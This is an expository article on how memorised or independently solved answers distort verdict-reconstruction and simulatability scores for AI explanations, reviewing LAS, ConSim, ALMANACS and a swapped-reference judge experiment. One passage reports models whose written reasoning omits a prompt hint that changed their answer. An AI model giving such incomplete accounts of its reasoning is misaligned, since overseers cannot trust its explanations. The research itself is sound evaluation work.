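# Benchmark contamination in verdict reconstruction: when a judge model remembers the answer instead of reading the rationale

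## What verdict reconstruction measures and how a remembered answer enters the score

Verdict reconstruction tests written explanations. A system makes a decision and writes down its reasons. A reader who has not seen the decision then tries to identify it, either from the reasons alone or from the reasons and the original case. Researchers apply the test to large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce new text. These models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, and the test is a first check on whether the justification is related to the answer it accompanies.

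The reader is often a language model too, since people are slow and expensive. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with recorded correct answers, and many benchmarks are public. Contamination means that a model's training data contained the items, their answers or close variants of them. A contaminated reader may name the right decision because it saw the case in training, and the reasons it was given may have contributed nothing. No published experiment appears to trace a memorised answer through a whole verdict reconstruction test. The argument that memory can distort the score has several steps, and the available studies each test one of them.

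### The test step by step

The test begins with an item, such as a forum post about two flatmates who quarrel over a broken lamp. A system reads the post and returns a verdict on whether the flatmate who borrowed the lamp is at fault, along with a rationale, the written reasons for that verdict. The experimenter gives the rationale to a reconstruction judge, with or without the post, but withholds the verdict. The judge predicts the system's verdict and scores a point if the two match. Some papers call the judge a simulator or a predictor, and call the measured property simulatability.

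The judge earns a point for matching the system's verdict, whether or not that verdict was right. Most benchmarks also record a gold label, the answer the dataset treats as correct (here perhaps the forum's majority vote). If the system was wrong, a judge that gives the gold label gets no point.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a strict form of the test, in which an independent model receives only the explanation and has to reproduce the decision. The reasoning is that the decision should be predictable from an explanation that captures how the system decided, but not from a decorative one.

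Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran a test of this kind with human readers. They used rationales from language models that compare two responses to an instruction and declare A better, B better, or a tie. The readers saw 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instruction or the responses, and had to say which preference each one expressed. In about half of the sample, the model's verdict disagreed with the human label. The readers recovered the model's verdict from 87% of those rationales and the correct one from 2%. A reader who simply supplied the correct answer would have failed on nearly all of them, so this is good evidence that a rationale can convey even a wrong verdict to an outside reader. It does not show how a model that remembers the items would perform as a reader.

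Some of this success is easy to achieve because a rationale may contain an explicit verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore masked explicit statements of preference and gave the texts to a classifier that checks whether one sentence implies another. On wrong verdicts, the classifier's inferred verdict still matched the model's choice 59.0% of the time and the human label 22.5% of the time. *READER* (2026), which presents a detector of machine-written text, uses an even simpler method, a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the rationale from BERT, an older language model. The detector's verdicts were highly predictable from its rationales.

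### Recovering a verdict and explaining it

A high score supports the claim that the rationale is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to recover the verdict. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express this through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a chain of thought C (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and an answer A, sufficiency requires a low H(A | C), the uncertainty about A that remains once C is known. They estimate it with a model other than the one that wrote the reasoning, to measure what an observer could learn from the text. But if this outside model already has the answer and can identify the question from C, its uncertainty will be low even when C is a poor basis for inferring the answer.

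A rationale can be sufficient even if it played no part in producing the verdict. To show that it did, Jia and colleagues require what they call necessity, meaning that the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing the reasoning changes the answer. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and observing the effect, so finished transcripts are not enough.

Jia and colleagues took questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and kept the cases where adding a hint to the prompt changed a model's answer. Four larger models read the reasoning and judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in only 54.3%. In the remaining cases, a reader might still have predicted the answer from the written reasoning, even though it did not acknowledge the hint's influence.

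A rationale may make the verdict easy to reconstruct because the system wrote it to fit that verdict. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) compares rationales that a model generates from the input alone with those it generates from the input and its predicted label. The rationales generated with the label were of higher quality and more indicative of it. They should do well in a reconstruction test, and the score would be the same whether the reasons led to the label or followed from it.

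Researchers disagree about how much an explanation has to disclose. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the output, and to satisfy causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness together. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is more lenient. It treats an explanation in words as a compressed account that shouldn't be expected to list every influence, and its practical standard is enough detail for an observer to reproduce the prediction. The paper concedes that a text can meet this standard and still omit a cue in the prompt that swayed the model. On its view such a text is incomplete, while a stricter critic would call it unfaithful. Either way, a perfect reconstruction score is compatible with a hidden influence.

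A rationale can be sufficient even when its reasons are false. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores rationales separately for the validity of their claims, coverage of the issues that matter, and support for the stated verdict, because a rationale can lead clearly to its verdict from a false premise. A careful reader would still name that verdict and score the point.

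There is also an older measure called sufficiency which involves no outside reader, and it is easy to confuse with this one. It applies to rationales that consist of words selected from the input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give it as

SUFF = s(x) − s(x_R)

where s is the probability that the system assigns to the class it originally predicted, x is the full input, and x_R is the input cut down to the selected words. A small difference means that those words are enough. A companion measure, comprehensiveness, deletes the selected words instead and looks for a large drop. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so "faithful" without a named criterion does not say very much. In both measures, however, the original system does the rereading.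 Verdict reconstruction hands the text to a different model, and the score then depends partly on what that model already knows.

### Four ways to name the right verdict

A judge can arrive at the system's verdict in four ways:

- by reading the rationale and following it, which is what the experimenter hopes to measure
- by remembering the gold label of this particular item, in the sense that training on the item and its answer has left the label retrievable
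- by solving the item afresh, with the skill and world knowledge it would bring to any case of the kind
- by giving the usual answer. If most posts in a forum end in "not at fault", a judge that always says so will often be right.

The judge prior is what the judge would answer without the rationale, whether by solving the problem, remembering the answer or guessing the usual one. Of these, only remembering requires contamination by the item itself. A judge can solve an unpublished problem, and it can learn the usual answer from general experience of the genre or from a few examples in its prompt. So a judge that does well without the rationale has a strong prior, but showing that the prior comes from memory takes further evidence. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, for instance, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suspect that their simulators solve the task directly, and they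 say that they did not work around contamination.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gives an example of further evidence. Language models sometimes choose the right option in a multiple-choice test when they see only the options. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the paper used prompts that included the question but gave no useful information in the options. In some prompts, all four options repeated the text of the correct answer, so the model had to guess its letter. In others, the options were blank or absent. A model could do better than always choosing the most common correct letter only if it had memorised the item together with its letter. From the results, the paper concludes that memorisation cannot explain the models' success without the question. It acknowledges that these prompts would not detect memorisation in a model trained on the same items with the options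 shuffled.

Always giving the most common answer can produce a high score. In the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, human annotators called a tie in 94.6% of safety comparisons, so a judge that always answered "tie" on safety would match them that often. Over all criteria and languages, a baseline that always gives the most frequent label reaches 66.0% accuracy, and only one of the twelve models did better. These figures measure agreement with human labels, and the baseline knows the label frequencies in advance. The same reasoning applies to a judge guessing a system's verdicts.

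A judge that reads the rationale can also miss a verdict that it would have got right from memory. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-5-mini had to check a grader's assessment. The model's rationale rejected the grader's claim, but its recorded verdict was that the grader was correct, which matched the ground truth. A judge that followed the rationale would have named the wrong verdict, while one that recalled the right answer would have matched the recorded verdict. The paper did not measure how often the verdict and rationale disagreed in this way.

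People who already know an outcome are in a similar position to a contaminated judge model. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), experts had to say whether a model's rationales were enough, on their own, to confirm a violation in a case before the European Court of Human Rights. They were instructed to read the entire decision first. This order makes sense because an expert has to know the case to notice what the rationales leave out. But the experts then know how the case ended, and it is hard to say how far that knowledge fills gaps in the rationales. With a contaminated judge model, the experimenter may not even know that the model has seen the case.

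### Why hiding the item may not help

Showing the judge the rationale without the item makes it harder to solve the case afresh, because the judge sees only the facts that the rationale mentions. This precaution may do little to stop the judge from remembering the answer. A model that saw the flatmates' post in training could probably identify it from "She borrowed the lamp without asking and then refused to pay for it."

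Research on abstention offers evidence of how much of a benchmark item can be recovered from the reasoning about it. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for getting models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. The method gives a model only the reasoning trace, asks it to reconstruct the question the trace most likely answers, and compares the result with the real question. A poor match suggests that the model answering the question misread it and should have abstained. Across four models and nine datasets, the method beat competing approaches in 33 of 36 settings. That result would be unlikely unless traces usually contained enough information to rebuild something close to the original question. The experiment did not test whether the rebuilt question then triggers recall of a gold label.

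Sometimes a single name might be enough for a judge model to recall the answer. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) addresses the concern that a model can answer a question about a court decision by relying on little more than the case's name. The experimenters replaced names and citations with invented ones and left the facts and structure unchanged. A rationale that cites a well-known case by name would pose the same risk in a reconstruction test, even if every other detail of the item were removed.

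### The no-rationale baseline and the reconstruction gain

Since no experimenter can be sure of keeping the prior out, the usual remedy is to measure it and subtract it. Write x for an item, r for the rationale, v for the system's verdict and N for the number of items. J(x, r) is the judge's answer when it sees item and rationale, J(x) is its answer when it sees the item alone, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

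Accuracy with the rationale: A = (1/N) Σ 1[J(x, r) = v]

No-rationale baseline: B = (1/N) Σ 1[J(x) = v]

Reconstruction gain: G = A − B

The subtraction comes from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They argue that a simulator's success is not evidence about an explanation if the simulator could have guessed the output from the input. They also discount success that comes from an explanation restating the output. To control for this, they check whether the simulator can name the output from the explanation alone, sort the items into "leaking" and "nonleaking", compute the average gain in each group, and take the mean of the two averages. They estimate that human-written explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in one dataset and about 97% in another.

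Their leakage check makes the same measurement as a reconstruction test that withholds the item, so one experimenter may count a rationale as sufficient where another would discard it as a leak. Memory can also affect the check. If a simulator recognises the item from its explanation and remembers the answer, it will appear to have found that answer in the text.

When the main test hides the item, it is better to show it in the baseline, to measure what the judge could have known without the rationale. If the baseline withholds both the item and the rationale, the judge has only a list of possible verdicts and can only give the usual one. That baseline misses memory entirely, because the judge needs the rationale to recognise the case. With the item shown, the gain over the baseline may be negative, because the judge sees the full item in the baseline but only a partial account of it in the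 main test.

In either form, the baseline mixes the effects of memory, skill and habit. Subtracting it removes an estimate of their combined effect but does not show which of them contributed.

### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items and matches the gold label on all but 150, which we call disagreement items. Suppose also that every rationale is clear enough that anyone who followed it would name the system's verdict. The table gives the expected scores of several imaginary judges. If a judge remembers only some of the answers, those are spread evenly over the items, and guesses are coin flips.

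| Judge | All 1,000 items | 850 agreement items | 150 disagreement items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every rationale | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the rationale, recalls every gold label | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores the rationale, recalls 60% of gold labels, guesses the rest | 71% | 80% | 20% |
| Ignores the rationale, solves items with 85% accuracy, errs independently of the system | 74.5% | 85% | 15% |
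| Recalls 60% of gold labels and trusts them over the rationale, otherwise follows it | 91% | 100% | 40% |

The judge that recalls every label does not use the rationales, so its 85% score is the system's accuracy. The 71% score comes from 600 recalled labels, 85% of which match the verdict (510 matches), and 400 guesses, half of which match (200). Remembered gold labels raise the score more when the system under test is more accurate. Someone who compares either score with the 50% expected from guessing could easily conclude that the rationales were informative.

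This shows up on the disagreement items, where a recalled gold label is always marked wrong. A test set can include more of these items by design. Poché and colleagues sample correct and incorrect predictions in equal numbers, so a simulator that always gives the gold label has an expected score of only 50%.

A judge can score well on disagreement items without reading the rationale. The fourth judge in the table scores low on these items because its errors are independent of the system's, but real models share errors. Among the five best models that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, when one was wrong about a comparison, another was wrong about it 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. A judge that solves the item itself and makes the same mistake as the system will match the wrong verdict without using the rationale. If the system's outputs were published, a judge might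 also have seen them and remember the wrong verdict.

Memory can lower the score too. The last judge in the table reads very well but rejects any rationale that contradicts a label it remembers. It loses 90 of the 150 disagreement items and scores 91%, although a judge that followed the rationales would score 100%. The effect on the gain is larger. A judge that could only guess at random without these rationales would go from 50% to 100% with them, a gain of 50 points. One that recalls every gold label but follows the rationale when they conflict goes from 85% to 100%, a gain of 15 points. One that recalls every gold label and always answers with it scores 85% in both conditions, so its gain is zero even though the rationales are perfectly clear.

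## Simulators that solve the task instead of reading the explanation

The best evidence that a judge can match a verdict by solving the item itself comes from research on simulatability, where the system under test is called the task model. Researchers first worried that explanations would give away the answer. After they changed the test to prevent that, they found simulators that scored well without any explanation.

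### Correcting for explanations that give the answer away

The score that Hase and colleagues proposed in 2020 was an early attempt to correct for both problems. It uses the reconstruction gain on each item:

d_i = 1[J(x_i, r_i) = v_i] − 1[J(x_i) = v_i]

The value is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. With n₁ leaking explanations, from which alone the simulator can name the output, and n₀ nonleaking ones, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is

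LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ d_i, summed over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ d_i, summed over the nonleaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, whatever their size. Since most explanations leak, this can change the result a great deal. Suppose 950 of 1,000 explanations leak and don't change the simulator's accuracy, while the other 50 lower it by 30 percentage points. The ordinary gain is then −1.5 points, and the LAS is −15.

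Something like this happened on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. One task model wrote its explanations from the input alone. The simulator predicted 93.72% of this model's outputs, but the LAS was −15.83. Hase and colleagues traced the low score to the nonleaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator. For a similar model that also used its answer to write explanations, the simulator predicted 99.97% of outputs and the LAS was 4.34. Human-written explanations had a LAS of 4.31 on SNLI and 14.73 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

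The simulator in these experiments was T5-Base, a small language model that Hase and colleagues trained on the task model's outputs. They randomly hid the input or the explanation during training so that the simulator learned to use either. Its answer without the explanation therefore reflected what it had learned about that task model. Today's judges usually have no such training. When they see only the item, they give their own answer to the question, so the baseline measures how often that answer matches the system's.

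### ConSim moves the explanations away from the test items

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) deals with leakage by changing where the explanations appear. It studies concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal activity using human-readable concepts. For instance, a classifier that sorts biographies by occupation might have a concept that responds to "teeth" and "dentistry" and counts in favour of "dentist".

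Their test has three phases. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of which concepts matter for each class. In the learning phase, it sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each prediction. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output on new texts. These come without explanations, because an explanation of a test item could reveal its label. The score is the proportion of predictions that match the classifier's.

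Each prompt used 40 texts, of which the classifier had labelled 20 correctly and 20 incorrectly. The experimenters divided them at random into 20 learning examples and 20 test items.

ConSim was designed mainly to rank methods of extracting concepts. But when GPT-4o-mini acted as the simulator and saw the real class names, its scores with and without explanations were indistinguishable. ConSim interprets this as a sign that the simulator "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts". A 2026 study with the same first author examined the problem directly.

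### The 2026 replication

Poché and colleagues used six datasets. IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, AG News contains news articles, Emotion and GoEmotions contain short texts labelled with a feeling, and BIOS contains biographies labelled with an occupation. BIOS and GoEmotions have 28 labels each, so they used groups of three labels that the classifier tended to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. This gave ten settings. For each, they drew 50 samples of 40 texts and pooled the results five samples at a time, so each reported score is based on 100 predictions.

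The task models were ready-made classifiers, one per dataset. The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. These are all fairly small language models, and they answered without writing reasoning first. According to the paper, larger or better models might behave differently.

They also added two kinds of explanation that ConSim had not covered. Attributions list the words that most influenced a prediction. Rationales are written justifications, and since a classifier can't write, a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, produced them. The simulators received seven types of prompt:

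| Prompt | What the simulator sees before the test item |
|---|---|
| B1 | Task description and class names |
| B2 | The same, plus 20 examples with the classifier's predictions |
| C1 | B1 plus a general explanation of the concepts behind each class |
| C2 | B2 plus the general concept explanation |
| C3 | C2 plus the concepts behind each example's prediction |
| A | B2 plus the most influential words in each example |
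| R | B2 plus a written rationale for each example |

C1 adds an explanation to B1, and the four prompts below it add explanations to B2, so the study measures each gain against the matching baseline.

### Why a score of 0.7 requires shared errors

The B1 prompt gives the simulator no information about the classifier it is supposed to predict, neither examples of its behaviour nor explanations. Poché and colleagues still found B1 scores above 0.7 on several datasets.

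Suppose the classifier got 50 of 100 test items right. A simulator that always gives the gold label would match the classifier on those 50 items and score 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 matches the classifier on 70 items. At most 50 of these can be items the classifier got right, so at least 20 must be items it got wrong. The simulator has therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's 50 errors.

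In general, let c be the proportion of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and e the proportion of its errors. The score is S = (c + e)/2. Since c cannot exceed 1,

e ≥ 2S − 1

which gives 0.4 for S = 0.7. If the simulator misses some of the correct answers, it must match even more of the errors. With c = 0.9, for example, e has to be 0.5.

The bound holds on average, but not necessarily for every reported score. The experimenters balanced right and wrong answers over all 40 texts in a sample, so the 20 test items may contain more of one than the other. If the classifier happened to get 54 of 100 pooled test items right, the simulator would need to match only 16 of the 46 errors, or 35%, to score 0.7.

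A simulator cannot produce these matches by knowing the gold labels. On a balanced sample, a simulator that scores 0.7 must disagree with the gold labels on at least 20 items in 100.

Random mistakes would not raise the score above 0.5 either. Suppose a simulator gives the gold label with probability g, regardless of whether the classifier was right. With two classes, it matches the classifier on a share g of the correct answers and 1 − g of the errors, so its score is 0.5 for any g. With three classes, if the simulator's wrong answers are divided evenly between the other two, the score is (1 + g)/4, which is never more than 0.5. To score higher, the simulator has to make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

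Two models can give the same wrong answer for ordinary reasons. A biography of a surgeon who mostly sees patients in a clinic could mislead both into answering "physician". The gold label may also be debatable. Hase and colleagues report in their 2020 study that when the first three of them played the simulator, their own answers to the underlying questions matched the recorded labels only 70% of the time on SNLI and 72% on CommonsenseQA. When a label is debatable, two models can agree on a reasonable answer and both be marked wrong.

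Language models share errors with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger overlap, with the models that failed a question picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These comparisons between language models are more directly relevant to verdict reconstruction than Poché and colleagues' pairing of language models with small classifiers, because the system under test is often a language model too.

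### IMDB and the limits of knowing the right answer

On IMDB, by contrast, the simulators' predictions matched the gold labels nearly 100% of the time with every type of prompt, according to the main text of the paper by Poché and colleagues. The appendix reports only a match rate above 90% for all four simulators with the B1 and C1 prompts. The simulators' predictions matched the classifier's only 45–53% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would.

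The simulators were very good at the original task, which made them poor at predicting a classifier that was wrong on half the sample. They behaved much like the imaginary judge that always gives the gold label.

This is also the result in which memory is hardest to rule out. IMDB is an old public dataset, and a simulator that had memorised its labels would produce these numbers, but so would one that could tell whether a review was favourable. A classifier built for the task had misclassified half of the reviews in the sample. A simulator that matched the gold label on more than 90% of the whole balanced sample must have matched it on more than 80% of that harder half. This might suggest memorisation, but a larger model may also understand sarcasm or mixed praise that a small classifier misses.

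Outside evidence gives reason to suspect that the simulators remember the answers, but it does not confirm this. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) presents a method for detecting benchmark items that a model saw in training. It treats AG News as a dataset already reported to be contaminated and includes IMDB in its tests. But a finding about one model's training data does not show that Qwen or Gemma can recall the label of a particular review. Poché and colleagues chose tasks that their simulators had surely met in training or could solve from general knowledge of language, and they ran no test to tell the two apart. They could have done so by comparing the IMDB reviews with equally difficult reviews published after the simulators were trained.

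### Small gains, with two exceptions

Explanations changed the scores very little. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 each averaged between about 0.64 and 0.68 over all settings with every type of prompt. Concept explanations generally added one to three points. Many of these gains were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the variation between settings. Attributions helped significantly only with Qwen, and written rationales did not reliably help any of the three.

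Llama-3.1-8B was the exception among the simulators. All five types of explanation lowered its average score, four of them significantly. Llama also agreed less with the classifiers in general, so Poché and colleagues suggested that it may be less capable of the task. That is plausible, but an experimenter who had used only Llama would have concluded that explanations do harm.

The quality of the explanations seemed to matter surprisingly little. For the group of dentist, physician and surgeon, one concept-extraction method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist" and showed no general concept for "surgeon". Both methods scored 0.712 when averaged over the three concept prompts.

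The experimenters also told Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". Its scores generally fell. The instruction gave Qwen no new information about when the classifier would answer differently.

Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulator had to distinguish labels such as anger, annoyance and neutral. The classifier was weak on this dataset, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.541. The simulators' scores without explanations were also lower than elsewhere, so the explanations had more room to help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) similarly notes that a gain near zero in its own tests may only mean that accuracy was already high without the explanation. Raw gains are therefore hard to compare between easy and difficult tasks, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026)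 also reports a normalised gain.

Poché and colleagues propose the "shortcut hypothesis" that the simulator's predictions come mainly from its prior knowledge of the task and that explanations change them only slightly. The GoEmotions results fit this well, because a simulator that cannot easily solve the task should rely more on the explanations. But the pattern would also appear if explanations of a poor classifier happened to be more informative, and the study did not vary task difficulty while holding the explanations constant.

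### Replacing the class names with codes

One way to stop a simulator from solving the task is to hide what the classes mean. ConSim did this in some prompts by replacing the class names with neutral codes, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". A simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but without examples or explanations it has no basis for choosing a code and should do no better than chance. With the class names hidden, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's score, so the remedy appeared to work.

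Poché and colleagues then asked what the simulator was getting from the explanations. They created a deliberately empty explanation, called classes-as-concepts, in which the only concept behind each class is the name of the class. With real class names in the prompt, this amounts to saying that the classifier chose "surgeon" because of "surgeon". As expected, it scored only 0.002 above the baseline without explanations, and the difference was not significant.

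When codes replace the class names, the same explanation connects Class_0 with "surgeon", so the simulator can solve the task itself again. With Qwen as the simulator, classes-as-concepts then beat every genuine method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works. Its average lead was 0.138 over the baseline without explanations and 0.022 over the best genuine method.

The small lead over the best genuine method raises a further doubt, because some of that method's own success with coded classes may have come from revealing the codes. It described "dentist" with "D.D.S." and "teeth", which would also tell a simulator what the code stood for. Poché and colleagues point out that removing class names from the explanations would not be enough to prevent this, because a synonym or a description can reveal the code just as well.

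The same problem arises with rationales in verdict reconstruction tests. If an experimenter replaces "at fault" and "not at fault" with "A" and "B", the judge still has to learn what each label means. Once it does, it can answer from its own opinion of the case.

### Did the simulators ignore the explanations?

The small gains have at least two possible causes. The simulators may have neglected useful information, or the explanations may have contained little that a simulator could use. Poché and colleagues acknowledge both, and say their results do not establish that the explanations went unused. They find it more plausible that the test has a weakness affecting all three kinds of explanation than that each kind failed separately, but they cannot rule out separate failures.

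The individual predictions don't settle the question either. Any two types of prompt led to the same prediction 77–90% of the time, so 10–23% of predictions changed. Explanations may have caused some of those changes, helping on some items and hurting on others. Other changes may have come from the examples, or just from a longer prompt.

An earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), removed the shortcut in another way, by using yes-or-no questions without an objective answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Mills, Su and colleagues argued that if a model usually answers calculus questions correctly, a good calculus lesson would help someone predict its answers while revealing nothing about the model. GPT-4 predicted how likely each of two language models was to answer yes. As in ConSim, the explanations accompanied the examples and not the test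 question.

None of the four explanation methods reliably improved predictions compared with giving no explanation. The average distance between predicted and actual probabilities (lower is better) was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other without explanations, and 0.09–0.10 and 0.08–0.10 with them. Explanations also brought no clear overall improvement for the human predictors who did part of the test. Removing the gold label therefore did not reveal a large effect of the explanations.

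Mills and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could use an explanation known to be informative. They built an artificial model that followed a simple mathematical rule and wrote explanations of it by hand. A vague description of the rule reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. A language model can therefore apply explanations from examples to new cases if the explanations are informative. The smaller simulators of Poché and colleagues may lack this ability, but it remains a serious possibility that the explanations were uninformative rather than ignored. An experimenter could distinguish the two by adding an explanation known to be informative to the test and checking whether the simulator's score rises.

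### What carries over to verdict reconstruction

In verdict reconstruction, the rationale belongs to the item the judge is deciding. In ConSim and its replication, the simulator has to work out a general pattern from explanations of other items and apply it to a new one, which is much harder. The small gains in those studies are therefore no reason to expect small gains from rationales in verdict reconstruction. The 2020 experiments, where the explanation accompanied the test item, found larger effects in some cases, such as 14.73 points for human explanations on CommonsenseQA.

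The B1 result applies more directly, because a judge that sees an item and the possible verdicts but no rationale is in the same position as a simulator with the B1 prompt. If a judge can match 40% of a system's errors without the rationale, its success on disagreement items doesn't prove that it read the rationale, so the no-rationale baseline has to be measured separately on those items. The study has no direct evidence about judges that see only the rationale, because its simulators always saw the test item.

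Poché and colleagues end with several recommendations for tests of this kind:

- include a larger share of the task model's errors than would occur naturally
- include a baseline, such as classes-as-concepts, that does nothing except leak the label
- use several simulators, report their results separately and prefer the more capable ones
- run enough random samples for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their significance
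- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from what it already knows.

Using more capable simulators has a drawback. Llama's results show why a weak simulator is risky, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one may therefore increase the number of wrong verdicts that it matches without using the rationale.

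Adding more of the task model's errors does not solve this either, because it only penalises a judge for giving the gold label. Hase and Potts (2026) select items differently in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, which trains models to write reasoning that helps a simulator predict their answers to related questions. The simulator sees the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the related question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests explanations in the same way, but adds a first round without the explanation. For part of their training data, Hase and Potts had a language model generate the related questions and kept those on which the simulator and the task model disagreed about the correct answer. On these questions the simulator cannot predict the task model's answer by giving its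 own, so it has to use the reasoning.

An experimenter could apply this rule to verdict reconstruction by keeping only the items on which the judge, without the rationale, disagrees with the system's verdict. This would exclude items where the judge makes the same error as the system, as well as items where it remembers a gold label that matches the system's verdict. The judge would still need a second run without the rationale on the selected items, because its answers may vary between runs. A judge guessing at random between two verdicts, for instance, would match the system's verdict on about half of the selected items in the second run, and an experimenter who assumed a baseline of zero would credit those matches to the rationale.

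## Judges that overrule the reference answer they are given

To match a verdict it disagrees with, a judge has to follow a text that contradicts its own answer, and language models don't always do this. The most direct evidence comes from a related task, grading answers to factual questions, in which the judge receives a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and has to say whether the two answers agree. In an experiment published in January 2026, researchers gave thirteen judges false reference answers. Many of the judges marked candidates wrong for giving exactly the answer in the reference.

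### The swapped-reference design

Every question in the experiment has an original reference, which is true, and a swapped one, which is false. It also has two candidate answers, one that agrees with each reference. For the question of who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor. This gives four pairings:

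| Reference shown to the judge | Candidate answer | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The correct grade depends only on whether the two answers agree, so the judge needs no knowledge of the book. Write r_o and r_s for the original and swapped references, and c_o and c_s for the matching candidates. The measure is the accuracy gap:

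Accuracy with original references: A_o = ½ [Acc(r_o, c_o) + Acc(r_o, c_s)]

Accuracy with swapped references: A_s = ½ [Acc(r_s, c_o) + Acc(r_s, c_s)]

Accuracy gap = A_o − A_s

A judge that only compares the candidate answer with the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that always grades against the true answer and ignores the reference scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A judge that grades properly when the reference is true but marks every answer incorrect when it is false has a gap of 50 points.

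The experimenters took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google), PopQA (questions about people, places and works of varying fame) and SciQ (school-level science questions). They added 452 from FreshQA, where some answers change over time.

Most of the false references came from two kinds of swap. A random swap inserts an unrelated answer, such as 126 for the number of University of California campuses (there are 10). For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as "glaciers" in place of the original reference, "volcanoes", for what Iceland is made of. The experimenters asked all thirteen judges whether each plausible answer was right and discarded any that even one accepted.

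Three of the judges were OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), three were Llama models from Meta, and seven were Qwen models from Alibaba. Two of the Qwen models were "thinking" variants, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The main grading prompt was a widely used template that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark.

### How far accuracy fell

The drops were largest on SciQ. Four of the judges show the range:

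| Judge | Original references | Random swaps | Drop, random swaps | Drop, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 points | 22 points |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 points | about 19 points |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 points | about 3 points |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 points | about 1 point |

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B did no better with random swaps than a judge that marked every answer incorrect. That turns out to be close to what they were doing, as the two pairings with a swapped reference show:

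| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Rejects the true answer, as it should | Accepts the answer that matches the reference, as it should |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the candidate answers that matched the reference. It also rejected most of the true answers, which a judge grading purely from its own knowledge would have accepted. It seems to have required agreement with both the reference and the facts, which is impossible under a random swap. The small thinking model made the opposite mistake, accepting nearly all the matching answers and most of the true ones, as if agreement with either were enough. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the reference altogether, and averaged about 35%.

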